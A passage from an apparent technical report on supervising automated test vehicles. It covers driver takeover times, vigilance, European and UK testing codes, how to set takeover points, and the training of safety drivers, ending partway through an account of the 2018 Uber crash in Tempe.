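These participants knew that something would go wrong, since each sat through 192 trials. When *T* was 2 seconds, the model predicted that an attentive driver would leave the road in 1.3% of failures, or in 4.4% if the driver was also doing a listening task. Mole and colleagues then added one second, the difference Zhang's meta-analysis had found between a first and a second takeover. On the two typical bends they modelled, one on a rural road and one on a motorway, the predicted share of failures in which the driver would leave the road rose above 75%.

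*Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, by Witt, Raisch and colleagues, reports a BMW test on highways in Phoenix, Arizona. Members of the public drove hands-free while a trained safety driver in the passenger seat secretly triggered two drifts towards the shoulder, the first with an urgent warning and the second without. The 18 drivers with usable recordings responded 0.42 to 1.44 seconds after the drift began, and they were significantly slower without the warning. The order of the drifts probably doesn't explain this, because practice should have made the second response faster.

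Drivers in a simulator did much worse than BMW's drivers, despite similar reaction times. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes an experiment in which a Level 2 system reached its limits in a bend. Steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, including the time needed to get hands onto the wheel, and all 32 participants crossed into the oncoming lane. BMW's drivers had a wide shoulder beside them, and several used some of it. Whether a response time is fast enough depends on how much room the car has.

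When a car closes on something ahead, drivers appear to respond to looming, the growth of an object's image as it approaches. Safe-D (2021), a US research programme, found that looming-based models described drivers' responses better than models with a fixed reaction time. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports a compatible result from recordings of ordinary Level 2 users. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car's approach to the vehicle ahead produced more looming than the researchers' model of human driving predicted.

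Looming is a poor early warning of a missed lane change, because a safety driver who waits until the approach looks alarming will have used up most of the distance. Wang and Zhou express looming as the closing speed divided by the remaining distance. At 80 km/h, it is only 0.07 per second when the cones are 300 metres away. It rises to 0.22 at 100 metres, about nine seconds later, and to 0.44 at 50 metres.

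There is no other cue either, because the car goes on driving normally. An experiment by de Winter, Stanton and other researchers suggests that people easily overlook this sort of fault. Participants responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian and a braking car. Zhang and colleagues report a mean response time of 0.87 seconds for the stop sign. But participants often didn't react at all when the automation failed in a way that left the car driving slowly.

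Even an alert safety driver may hesitate at the cones, because the car could still move over a moment later. The experiments with drifting cars hardly measure this hesitation, since nobody expects a car that is leaving the road to correct itself. None of these studies timed how quickly drivers responded when a car failed to change lanes. The test plan can make the decision easier by setting a point by which the car must have started to indicate, which gives the driver something definite to check.

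The main studies cover different parts of the takeover, so their times are not interchangeable:

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Not included in the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixit and colleagues | Alarm | Driver assumes manual control | Noticing a failure unaided; steadying the car |
| Zhang and colleagues | Alarm or visible event | First braking, steering or button press | Steadying the car |
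| Mole and colleagues | Steering fault begins | Driver pulls a paddle behind the wheel | Reaching for the wheel, as hands were already on it; steadying the car |
| Witt and colleagues | Car starts to drift | Hands on wheel, then first steering | Steadying the car |
| Wang and Zhou | Driver's first braking or steering | Automation switches off | Noticing and deciding; steadying the car, which they analyse separately |

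### Control after the takeover

The danger often keeps growing after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and examined 6,206 in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of the cases where the driver braked or steered, the driver began doing so before the automation switched off.

In 2,031 of the events, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision (the time until impact if neither vehicle changed speed) was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. A plan that treats the car as safe once the automation is off therefore underestimates the time needed by at least a second.

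Late takeovers also lead to rougher steering. In the experiment by Mole and colleagues, halving the time left before the car would leave the road increased the largest steering movement by about 80%. Some of BMW's drivers reacted so strongly that the safety driver stepped in to steady the car, although nobody lost control. A sharp pull on the wheel may do no harm in an empty lane, but at the roadworks it could send the car across the left lane and into the barrier, or into an overtaking vehicle.

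People can also press the wrong pedal, or misremember which one they pressed. OEM Off-Highway's *New Report Analyzes Safety of Humans Reacting to Autonomous Vehicle Failures* described a small study in which drivers took over at 55 or 65 mph after a sound and a visual warning. More than three-quarters of them steered and accelerated instead of braking, and a third of those believed they had braked. All the drivers performed better at the lower speed.

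A fast response may be a bad sign. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) cites earlier studies in which quick takeovers came with smaller safety margins, abrupt braking or large sideways movements. Part of the reason is that people respond fastest when they are already in trouble. Developers assessing safety drivers should therefore look at the car's path and braking as well as the response time.

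After a takeover, a driver's attention takes longer to recover than their steering. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues) cites on-road research in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds after a takeover before they watched the road ahead as much as in normal manual driving. The automation had freed those drivers from watching the road. A safety driver who has been watching throughout should recover faster, but it would still be sensible to avoid scheduling another demanding manoeuvre straight after a takeover.

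### Why watching gets harder as failures get rarer

People are poor at watching for things that rarely happen. Psychologists call the resulting drop in performance the vigilance decrement and have studied it since Mackworth's research on radar operators in the 1940s. This is a problem for developers because each improvement to the software gives the safety driver less to do and fewer reminders that the car can fail.

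Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, asked people to watch for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. Participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning (Space Daily, *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?*, 2018), and their reactions slowed. Participants also found the task demanding and stressful, so a driver who looks idle may be working hard. In a follow-up study, drivers' ability to react to hazards the car had missed fell by up to 21% after 40 minutes (Auto Dealer Today, *Study*, 2019).

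*Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reports that in vigilance tasks generally, most of the decline in performance comes in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off for the next 30 to 90. A safety driver may therefore have lost much of their initial alertness long before a break is due.

Not every experiment finds a clear decline. *Mind the road*, a simulator study that also recorded brain activity, found that time on task had no significant overall effect on how quickly people responded to hazards. Responses slowed slightly under partial automation but stayed fairly stable in manual driving. The 30% figure is best read as a warning about what can happen within 40 minutes, since the size of the loss varies with the task.

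On the road, failures can be far rarer than in any of these experiments. Dixit and colleagues found that by the end of the 2014–2015 reporting period, Google's cars had about 0.18 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or one every 5,600 miles. At an average of 25 mph, that is more than 220 hours of watching between disengagements. McWilliams and Ward list 20 papers on vigilance in partly automated driving. Only two used real roads, and the longest drive lasted an hour.

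The Californian records hint that rare failures slow drivers' reactions less when an alarm sounds. Mercedes-Benz had almost one disengagement per mile over the period and Google about one per 900 miles, yet their drivers' average reaction times to system failures were the same. The comparison is loose, as the companies used different cars and drivers. Within each company, reaction times rose with miles driven, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to growing trust. But the correlations were only 0.12 and 0.16, so mileage explained less than 3% of the variation.

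Trust also affects unprompted takeovers. A driver who has rarely seen the car fail will tend to assume it can handle the situation. ISO warns that long experience with few disengagements can lead to complacency, and notes that frequent disengagements might improve takeovers by making drivers less trusting. Failures are therefore probably hardest to catch late in a successful test programme, when the team feels safest. Response times measured in the first week may underestimate how long drivers take to respond by the sixth month.

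### Choosing a response time for trained drivers

*Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) found no universally accepted threshold for a safe takeover time. It notes that earlier studies suggested around seven seconds, but those studies concern customers who may have been doing something else when the takeover request came. A safety driver should be able to respond sooner to an alarm, though it is hard to say by how much.

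Liang and colleagues contrast the Californian average of about 1.1 seconds, calculated from the four manufacturers' data, with the 2.72 seconds in Zhang's meta-analysis, and conclude that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. The setting probably accounts for some of the gap, since Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road studies with faster responses than in simulators. But it can't account for all of it, because the Californian drivers were also trained, were watching the road and had no other task.

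Simulators are still the only place to safely repeat a dangerous failure hundreds of times from an exact starting point. Zhang and colleagues think simulators may correctly show what makes people take over faster or slower, even if the measured times are inaccurate. Test tracks add a real car and real forces, but participants there have good reason to expect a surprise. BMW's method of triggering faults in traffic is the most realistic, but its safety drivers could trigger a fault only when the participant was attentive and no other vehicle was in the way.

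Road-test records cover real safety drivers and real failures, but they contain many easy cases. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), only a tiny fraction of disengagements relate to safety, and in some of those the operator steps in cautiously to avoid a potential collision. Developers want this caution, but it means the records show few takeovers made as quickly as a driver can. The records also don't usually show when a driver who received no alert could first have noticed the fault.

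Some results from ordinary drivers should carry over to trained ones. Holding a phone will slow any driver, and a gentle fault will be harder to notice than a violent one. Training and experience may remove much of the one-second penalty for a first takeover, but it would be unwise to assume that they also remove the vigilance decrement or the trial-to-trial variation in one person's responses. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in a car that seemed to drive itself and told them they did not have to watch the road. The assessors generally stayed attentive anyway, but the sessions were short, and expertise may help less in the third hour of an uneventful shift.

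Four seconds from the alarm to the driver's first input is a reasonable starting figure for a prompted takeover by a trained driver with hands near the wheel, because it covers about 99% of the Californian cases on the lognormal estimate. For a missed lane change, the developer has no published figure to use and should measure its own drivers' response times. On a track, a team can make the car skip some lane changes without telling the driver which, and time the response from the point where the car should have started to indicate. Some of these trials should come late in a long session, with many correct lane changes between the skipped ones.

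A few on-time responses are weak evidence that late ones are rare. If a driver responds within the limit in all of 20 trials, the true rate of late responses could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. To lower that bound to 1%, the team would need about 300 trials with no late responses. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but a driver who has been through 300 of them will be unusually well prepared for the next.

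## Setting the point at which the driver must intervene

The main European guides to road testing tell the safety driver to be ready at all times, but give no distance or time at which the driver must act. The test organisation has to work out this takeover point for each test, making it early enough to avoid a crash but not so early that it spoils the test.

### What the European guides require

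*Recommendations for European framework for testing on public roads* (Hidalgo, Luján and colleagues, 2025; version posted April 2026) sets out the FAME project's full framework. The safety operator must supervise the vehicle and take control in "any eventuality that poses a risk situation" for people in the vehicle or other road users.

That wording covers a car that fails to move over for roadworks, but it doesn't help the driver decide when to intervene. There is hardly any risk yet when the cones are 300 metres away, but a driver who waits until they are 30 metres away has very little time to act. FAME calls the operator the "ultimate safety fallback", so somebody has to decide at what point between those distances the operator must take over.

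The operator may instead order a minimal risk manoeuvre, but that is a poor choice at the cones because the ADS keeps driving during the manoeuvre, using the same software that seems to have missed the obstacle. The order makes more sense when the car is driving well and something else is wrong, for example if the operator feels ill.

The numbers in the recommendations concern the equipment. In the proving-ground tests, the operator must be able to override the system with less than 300 newtons on the brake pedal, at 100 km/h or the system's top speed if that is lower. The steering test takes place at 70% of the system's top speed and allows an effort of up to 50 newtons.

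Another test covers the emergency disconnection, a control that cuts the ADS off from the steering, brakes and accelerator. The car approaches an object at 30 km/h, and the operator disconnects the system at a distance determined by the applicant's declared strategy. To pass, the ADS must switch off and the car must stop accelerating. The car must also not brake for the object unless the applicant has declared that it will. Without that declaration, a safety driver who only disconnects the system will keep rolling towards the object.

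None of these track tests checks whether the car moves out of a blocked lane. In the lane change test, the car has to avoid another vehicle heading for the same space. In the emergency braking test, the car approaches a stationary target at 20, 40 and 60 km/h, and Hidalgo and colleagues list an impact speed of 35 km/h for the fastest run. A car can therefore pass even if it cannot stop for an obstacle from 60 km/h, let alone 100. The validator may add other scenarios, and should for any car that will encounter roadworks.

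Under AustriaTech's *Code of Practice* (2022), a non-binding guide from the Austrian government's mobility agency, operators must understand the system's limits well enough to recognise when to intervene, and must be able to override the system at any time. The guide comes close to listing triggers for intervention when it defines an "unplanned disengagement" as one that may follow from an operational reason, such as an obstacle on the road, or from a critical situation, such as a near miss or technical malfunction.

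The Austrian test report doesn't have to include planned disengagements. If a test plan sets the point at which the driver must intervene if the car fails, the team should still report a takeover at that point as unplanned, because it did not plan the failure. Otherwise, a team could leave the takeover out of the report by arguing that it was planned.

The UK government's *Code of Practice* (2023) is more specific about the driver's duties. The safety driver must supervise the vehicle at all times, make sure it obeys traffic law, and resume control if necessary, even when the system issues no takeover demand. The code recommends logging data at least ten times a second and recording the time of every intervention, but it gives no threshold for intervening.

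The UK government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), guidance for services without a safety driver, restated in March 2026 that ordinary trials need a driver who is ready, able and willing to resume control. The Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), the page that carries the trial code, says a revision of the code on 24 June 2026 was meant to "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements". A team planning a British trial should therefore check its takeover rules against the current wording.

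The guides rightly don't set a distance, because the right figure depends on the speed, the brakes, the road surface and the driver, and a single number would be wrong for most tests. The test organisation therefore has to choose a figure and defend it. BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), a British specification for safety cases, covers the evidence that overrides are reliable enough to count as a safety measure, both in emergencies and in "proactive takeovers". Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, add that a safety case must cover which failures to expect and how well people can supervise a system that fails in those ways. For the blocked lane, the test organisation needs a figure in metres and evidence that its drivers can meet it.

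### Choosing a trigger

Distance is the easiest trigger to check afterwards, because the recording shows where the car was when the driver acted. Some track protocols instead use time to collision, which converts to a distance at a known speed. The *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Front Crash Prevention 2.0 Test Protocol* (2025) from IIHS, the US insurers' road safety institute, has the driver steer away to abort certain runs when the car is 1.75 seconds from the target, which is 24.3 metres at 50 km/h and 34.0 metres at 70 km/h. NHTSA's *FCW NCAP Test Procedure* (2013), an older test of collision warnings, sets the limit at 1.9 seconds, or about 38 metres, for a car at 72 km/h.

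A team testing an automated car should not copy these figures, because NHTSA's test driver operates the accelerator manually throughout the run, so never has to take back control, and knows that a swerve is coming. The time needed also depends on speed. To stop in time, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² must start reacting 2.7 seconds from the obstacle at 60 km/h and 3.5 seconds from it at 100 km/h.

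Drivers can't judge distances in metres accurately at speed, so a distance trigger needs a cue they can see or hear, such as a roadside board or a tone from the car's positioning equipment. This is simple on a track, but on public roads it works only for obstacles the team knows about. AustriaTech requires an inspection of the route before the test application, and British highway authorities can tell a team about planned roadworks, but neither helps with unexpected obstacles such as a van that has just broken down.

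Unexpected behaviour, such as a missing indicator, can give the driver a reason to act while the cones are still far away. But people differ on what counts as "unexpected", so naming the missing action and the place, for instance "no indicator at the 260-metre board", is better than asking the driver to watch for odd behaviour.

A breach of traffic rules is a trigger that every licensed driver understands and that the British code effectively requires. This trigger is little help with a missed lane change, since staying in lane is legal until shortly before the cones. It can also cause needless takeovers. Hidalgo and colleagues' application template gives the example of a system that crosses solid lines to get round an obstacle. If the authority has accepted that behaviour, a driver who intervenes at every solid line will never let the system complete the manoeuvre.

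The safety driver should take over whenever the car leaves its ODD, however well it is driving. One example vehicle that Hidalgo and colleagues assess may drive only on urban roads at up to 50 km/h, in temperatures above 3°C and without bad weather. Roadworks are also a boundary of its ODD, so the safety driver should take over on seeing the cones, without waiting to see how the car responds. The car has to monitor boundaries that are harder to notice and alert the driver to them, since few drivers could tell 4°C from 2°C through a windscreen.

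A system warning is loud, unambiguous and easy to find in the log. The driver should act on every warning, but the system may not give one every time the driver needs to intervene.

A driver who takes over because of doubt can catch problems that nobody thought to list. Doubt is also the least consistent trigger, since it varies with experience, tiredness and trust in the car. Frequent cautious takeovers also leave engineers with little to study. The plan should still let drivers take over when in doubt without having to justify it on the spot, because drivers who expect an argument after every early takeover will start to wait.

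Most plans will need several of these triggers, and whichever comes first should set the takeover point. The driver may take over before that point but no later.

### The last safe moment at 100 km/h

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) towards a stationary obstacle and hasn't changed lanes. The distance needed to stop is:

d = *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* is the time before braking starts and *a* is the deceleration. A system that brakes at 5 m/s² can still stop if it starts braking 77 metres from the obstacle. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond travels 42 metres before braking and, at 7 m/s², another 55 metres while braking, so that driver must decide 97 metres from the obstacle.

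At 97 metres, the system could start braking up to 20 metres, or 0.7 seconds, later and still stop in time. The driver has to intervene before knowing whether it would have braked in time.

If the driver waits to see whether the system will avoid the obstacle, and starts to react only at 77 metres, when the system can no longer do so, the car hits the obstacle at about 60 km/h.

| Speed | System must brake by | Driver needing 0.8 s must decide by | Driver needing 1.5 s must decide by | Driver needing 2.5 s must decide by |
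|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 28 m | 33 m | 45 m | 62 m |
| 80 km/h | 49 m | 53 m | 69 m | 91 m |
| 100 km/h | 77 m | 77 m | 97 m | 125 m |

At 100 km/h, a driver who responds in 0.8 seconds can wait until the last moment at which the system could still act and then stop in time. But 0.8 seconds is only the Californian average for responses to an alarm. With a more cautious allowance of four seconds for a prompted takeover, the driver must decide to intervene 166 metres before the point where the car has to stop.

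The takeover point also depends on the assumed braking. Hidalgo and colleagues' brake test for passenger cars requires an average deceleration of at least 6.43 m/s² from 100 km/h and a stop within 70 metres of the driver first touching the pedal. If the car takes the full 70 metres, the driver with a 1.5-second response must decide at 112 metres. If the road is wet and the car manages only 5 m/s², the driver must decide at 119 metres. A takeover point calculated for dry asphalt may therefore be too late after rain.

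### What an early takeover spoils

If the driver takes over at 97 metres, the run does not show whether the car would have stopped on its own. At that distance it needed to brake at only 4 m/s², which is well within its ability. Recording the run as either a braking failure or a pass would therefore be unjustified.

The lane change has to begin much earlier. To move 3.5 metres sideways without exceeding UNECE's lateral acceleration target of 1 m/s², a car needs about 3.7 seconds, in which it covers 104 metres at 100 km/h. Indicating for three seconds beforehand brings the total to about 187 metres. If the car is still driving straight at 97 metres without indicating, it is already too late for an unhurried lane change, so a takeover there doesn't invalidate that part of the test.

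It therefore makes sense to test the lane change and the emergency stop in separate runs. In the lane-change run, the driver can take over as soon as the car has missed the lane change. In the emergency-stop run, the team needs a way to let the car continue towards the obstacle.

A driver who is slow to respond can still make the lane change hard to test. If the driver needs four seconds, the takeover point is 166 metres from the obstacle, so the driver must intervene before a car due to start changing lanes at 120 metres has begun to move across. The team then has to make the obstacle harmless, show that its drivers respond faster, or test only whether the car can change lanes earlier than it normally would. The last option is a fair test only if the car's design allows such an early change.

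### Letting the car run on safely

Starting at lower speeds is sensible, but it doesn't remove the conflict. At 60 km/h, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds must decide to intervene a full second before the system's last chance to brake, compared with 0.7 seconds before it at 100 km/h. If the driver waits until that last chance at 60 km/h, the car still hits the obstacle at about 56 km/h. Very slow runs do limit the damage, because a car approaching at 20 km/h can't hit the obstacle faster than that.

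Slow runs also show the team when the car normally starts to brake. At 100 km/h, a system that usually brakes at 3 m/s² would start braking about 129 metres from the obstacle. If it has done so in every earlier run, a car that isn't braking at 110 metres is behaving unusually, and the driver can take over at 97 metres with more confidence that something is wrong.

IIHS starts at 50 km/h and raises the speed in steps of 10 km/h to a maximum of 70, but only if the car has slowed by an average of at least 39 km/h over three valid runs. These small steps keep the impact speed fairly low if the car fails to avoid the target at the next speed. For example, a car that slows by exactly 39 km/h at 60 and by the same amount at 70 will hit the target at 31 km/h.

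IIHS can allow such impacts because it uses soft targets shaped like a car and a motorcycle. Each braking run ends when the test car hits the target or avoids it, so the driver doesn't have to intervene. In runs towards a real lorry trailer, however, IIHS has the driver steer away. A developer who wants to test at 100 km/h would need to confirm that the target is suitable for that speed. Hitting cones does little damage, provided there is nothing solid behind them.

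An empty escape lane lets the driver steer around the obstacle if braking is no longer enough. NHTSA's procedure keeps vehicles and objects at least one lane width from either side of the car's path, and IIHS keeps 3 metres clear. This works when the left lane is meant to be free. If a run tests whether the car waits for a vehicle approaching on the left, the escape route must be on the right or the obstacle must be soft.

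An automatic abort can brake later than a safety driver can because it reacts faster. Suppose a separate computer tracks the distance to the obstacle and applies the brakes within 0.2 seconds of reaching a set distance. If the car is travelling at 100 km/h and the abort brakes at 7 m/s², that distance can be as short as 61 metres. By then the car has passed the 77-metre point where the system under test needed to start braking at 5 m/s², so the system has clearly failed to do so. The positioning equipment that IIHS fits to its test cars is accurate to about 2 centimetres, so measuring the distance to a fixed obstacle on a track shouldn't be the difficult part.

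The abort must not depend on the software under test, just as Hidalgo and colleagues want the override and the emergency stop to be independent of the driving algorithms. It must also apply the brakes, because disconnecting the ADS alone would leave the car coasting. The driver is still a poor backup. If the abort fails 61 metres from the obstacle and the driver responds 1.5 seconds later, the car hits the obstacle at about 81 km/h. A team that relies on an automatic abort therefore still needs a soft obstacle or an empty lane.

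Most of these options are unavailable on public roads, so the driver has to take over early. Engineers can then use the recorded data to simulate what the software would have done next. A simulated stop is weaker evidence than a real one, but losing some information is acceptable if it avoids a crash into roadworks.

### Braking or steering

For most takeovers at a blocked lane, the driver should brake first. Braking keeps the car in its own lane, and even if it comes too late to prevent a collision, it lowers the impact speed. An early takeover allows gentler braking. A driver who gets the signal at 170 metres and responds in 1.5 seconds needs only about 3 m/s² to stop from 100 km/h, which is easier for the traffic behind to react to.

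Steering becomes useful when the car is too close to stop. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the time needed to move sideways stays about the same. Moving 3 metres across and straightening up takes about 1.7 seconds with a sharp sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². At 100 km/h the car covers 48 metres in that time, less than the 55 metres it needs to stop. At 60 km/h it needs 29 metres to swerve but only 20 to stop. On these rough figures, swerving takes less distance than stopping above about 90 km/h, but it is much easier to get wrong.

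The driver needs to check the next lane separately because the test car may have stayed in its lane for a good reason, such as a vehicle coming up on the left. An earlier glance in the mirror may also be out of date. If that vehicle is doing 130 km/h and the test car 100, a gap of 80 metres shrinks to 47 metres in four seconds, which is close to the minimum gap for a regular lane change. If the driver has slowed down before steering out, the car needs a larger gap.

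The plan should therefore allow steering only when the driver or another crew member is continuously watching the target lane, or when the track team is keeping it empty. On a public road where nobody is continuously watching that lane, the driver should stay in lane and brake. An exception may be necessary if people are directly ahead, but nobody can make that decision in advance from a table of distances.

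The driver must also know how each control affects the automation. In Hidalgo and colleagues' standard test, any override ends automated driving, but an applicant may declare that overrides work differently. If braking switches off the whole system, the driver has to steer as well, so both hands should be on the wheel before the driver brakes. If the system keeps steering while the driver brakes, it might start the overdue lane change during braking.

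Pressing the wrong pedal could be worse than doing nothing. In Hidalgo and colleagues' accelerator test, the operator presses the pedal fully just as the car begins to brake for a stationary vehicle, and the expected result is a collision. The test confirms that the car follows the operator's input, even if that input is a mistake.

### A sample test-plan entry

The entry below is for a track test of the lane change alone. The car must be able to make regular lane changes at 100 km/h, and its design must allow it to start one at the distances given. Distances are measured from the car's front bumper to the first cone.

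| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Situation | Dry, straight, two-lane track. The car approaches at 100 km/h in the right-hand lane, which a row of cones closes. There is nothing solid behind the cones. Track control keeps the left lane empty. |
| Expected behaviour | The car indicates left by the 260 m board, starts moving left by the 170 m board and is fully in the left lane before the first cone. |
| Takeover point | The 170 m board, where a tone also sounds. The driver takes over there unless the car is already moving left. |
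| Earlier or later triggers | The driver takes over at once if the car gives a warning, leaves its lane to the right or turns back after starting to cross, or if the driver has any doubt about safety. |
| Action | Hold the wheel and brake to a stop in the right-hand lane. Steer left only if the car can't stop in time and track control has not reported anything in the left lane. If the car is already crossing, steer it into whichever lane is clear and brake there. |
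| Who may call it | The safety driver, the engineer in the passenger seat or track control. The driver obeys every call to take over. Nobody may tell the driver to wait. |
| Result | A takeover at the 170 m board because the car has not started to move left is a missed lane change. Record stopping ability as "not tested". A takeover for doubt alone is inconclusive. |
| Rerun | Repeat the run if the speed was wrong by more than 1.6 km/h in the three seconds before the 260 m board, if anything entered the left lane, or if the takeover was inconclusive. Keep the original record. |
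| Stop the series | After two missed lane changes, or after any contact with the cones. |

The 170-metre takeover point is the 166 metres needed for a four-second response, rounded up. The 260-metre board gives the car just over three seconds to indicate before it has to move. A team whose drivers have responded faster in its own measurements could move both boards closer to the cones, but should do so before the series starts.

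The takeover point should keep the car well away from the cones in most runs, but it doesn't make every failure recoverable. If the car starts to cross and turns back with 100 metres left, a driver who takes four seconds to react will reach the cones before touching the brake, so there must be nothing solid behind them.

The speed tolerance comes from NHTSA's warning test, which also treats a run as invalid if the driver brakes too early or the car strays too far from the centre of its path. These rules exclude runs in which the test itself went wrong, but a missed lane change in a valid run has to stay in the results, however many good runs follow. NHTSA also sets the pass mark in advance, at five successful runs out of seven. A developer may prefer a stricter mark for lane changes, but should also fix the number of runs beforehand, or the team will be tempted to keep driving until the car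 has passed often enough.

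## Selecting, training and supervising safety drivers

A takeover point is useful only if the driver is watching the road when the car reaches it. Employers can make that more likely through hiring, training and breaks, but they also have to check what drivers do when alone in the car. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking down. The driver had completed the company's training and had recently received a performance award. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows how each safeguard failed.

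### Selection and training

The industry's own baseline is the voluntary *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a programme of an SAE International affiliate. The document covers people who supervise Level 4 and 5 prototypes from inside the vehicle on public roads, but not Level 3.

Applicants need a valid licence, at least three years' driving experience and no serious moving violations, such as drink-driving or street racing, in the three years before applying. The employer also checks for felonies over at least the same period, arranges a drug test and assesses basic driving skills. These checks don't show whether someone can watch an uneventful road for two hours. Interviews and questionnaires are a better guide, because the consortium wants candidates who are interested in the technology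 but expect it to fail.

Training starts without automation. Trainees learn stopping distances and evasive manoeuvres in the classroom and on a closed course, then drive manually in conditions like those the prototype will face. They move on to the automated system only after passing a written exam and a driving test. They then learn each sensor's weaknesses, the system's known limits and how to tell whether it is engaged.

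Back on the closed course, trainees first watch the car handle scripted situations with known outcomes. Instructors then introduce faults, or situations beyond the system's abilities, and the trainee has to take over. The first stage matters as much as the second for recognizing a missed lane change, because drivers can't tell that the car is late to indicate unless they know where it normally starts. The consortium allows simulators for high-risk faults but says trainers should never inject faults on public roads.

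On their first road drives, trainees may ride along or act as co-driver before supervising the system themselves. Experienced staff check their skills in increasingly complex traffic. Qualified drivers retake tests on their driving and on the current hardware and software. They also return to the track to practise skills they rarely need on the road. Managers brief the crew at least once a day on software updates and known limitations. An update could alter where the car begins a lane change, so a driver who missed the briefing might intervene too early or too late.

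The consortium doesn't set a required response time for drivers, so a driver could pass every stage without anyone measuring whether they can take over by the point set in the test plan. Adding timed takeovers to the closed-course test would provide that measurement.

### Breaks and shifts

The consortium's baseline is a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, adjusted for the difficulty of the route, the maturity of the system and how rested the driver is. These breaks can't keep a driver fully alert, because attention can fall substantially within the first 15 minutes of monitoring.

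The consortium found no definitive research on shift length for safety drivers, so it tells employers to adapt US federal limits from other transport jobs. These allow pilots eight or nine hours of flight time, bus drivers ten hours at the wheel and lorry drivers eleven. Such limits are probably too long for someone supervising a prototype, because a lorry driver, unlike a safety driver, has to keep steering. Before the Tempe crash, Uber allowed ten hours of driving and required a break only after four and a half. It later cut time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two.

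### What the SAE standards add

J3018, SAE International's guidance for road-testing prototypes, covers Levels 3 to 5, including the Level 3 prototypes that the consortium leaves out. According to Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*, the 2019 revision recommends training in emergency handling and evasive driving for drivers of early prototypes, who have to intervene more often. It also recommends two people in each test vehicle.

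The newer J3300/3, which SAE International issued on 20 July 2026, certifies individual drivers. To obtain this endorsement to the foundational J3300 certificate, a driver must pass an examination in fallback test driving given by a J3300-certified examiner. An independent administrator, Probitas Authentication, keeps the records, and test tracks can use the endorsement levels to find qualified drivers.

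SAE International's public summary doesn't list the exercises or pass marks, so a track operator that asks for the certificate should find out whether the examination includes a failure without an alarm. Even a demanding examination can test only what drivers do when they know someone is assessing them.

### One person or two

In a two-person crew, the safety driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. The co-driver monitors the system's displays, takes notes and can warn the driver of possible problems. For example, the co-driver may point out that the car has missed a lane change, so the driver does not have to detect the failure alone.

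The consortium recommends at least two people during early-stage testing but doesn't say when one is enough. Uber switched to one in September and October 2017, after fitting a tablet that let the driver log an event with one or two touches. The company told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test vehicles. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, were using two people when Fortune (2019) compared them.

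There is a reasonable case for having the driver work without a co-driver once the system logs most events itself. A co-driver with little to do may become bored too, or distract the driver by talking. The consortium tries to prevent such distraction by limiting conversation to the safe operation of the vehicle.

The NTSB objected that Uber had removed the second person from the car while giving the driver more to do. Even a brief touch on the tablet meant looking away from the road. A colleague in the next seat also reminds the driver to do the job properly, which matters more as the software improves, because it is harder to stay alert when failures are rarer. Companies are likely to remove the second person just as the driver's task becomes harder. If they do, they should at least not have the driver take any notes while the car is moving, and they should install a camera that reacts immediately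 when the driver looks away.

### What driver-facing cameras detect

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends monitoring that can warn the driver about reduced alertness, eyes off the road, head position or hands too far from the wheel. If the equipment only records, someone should review the recordings periodically. The monitoring system must also be mature technology, so that the crew is not testing two unproven systems at once.

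Uber's cars had a cabin camera that only recorded. Managers rarely watched the footage, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy through these reviews. The company dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Because there were so few checks, nobody knows how many other drivers broke the policy.

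After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. The system would detect someone watching a phone, but not someone looking at the road and thinking about something else. Timed takeovers on a track remain a better check for that kind of distraction.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's modified Volvo was driving itself at about 70 km/h on a dry, lit road. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any pedestrian crossing.

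The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching several times, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. Uber hadn't programmed it to expect people to cross there, although its drivers regularly encountered jaywalkers and trained for them.

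The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait a second before emergency braking so that it would not react violently to false alarms, and it gave the driver no alert during that second. It sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact. It planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had ruled out hard braking once a crash was unavoidable.

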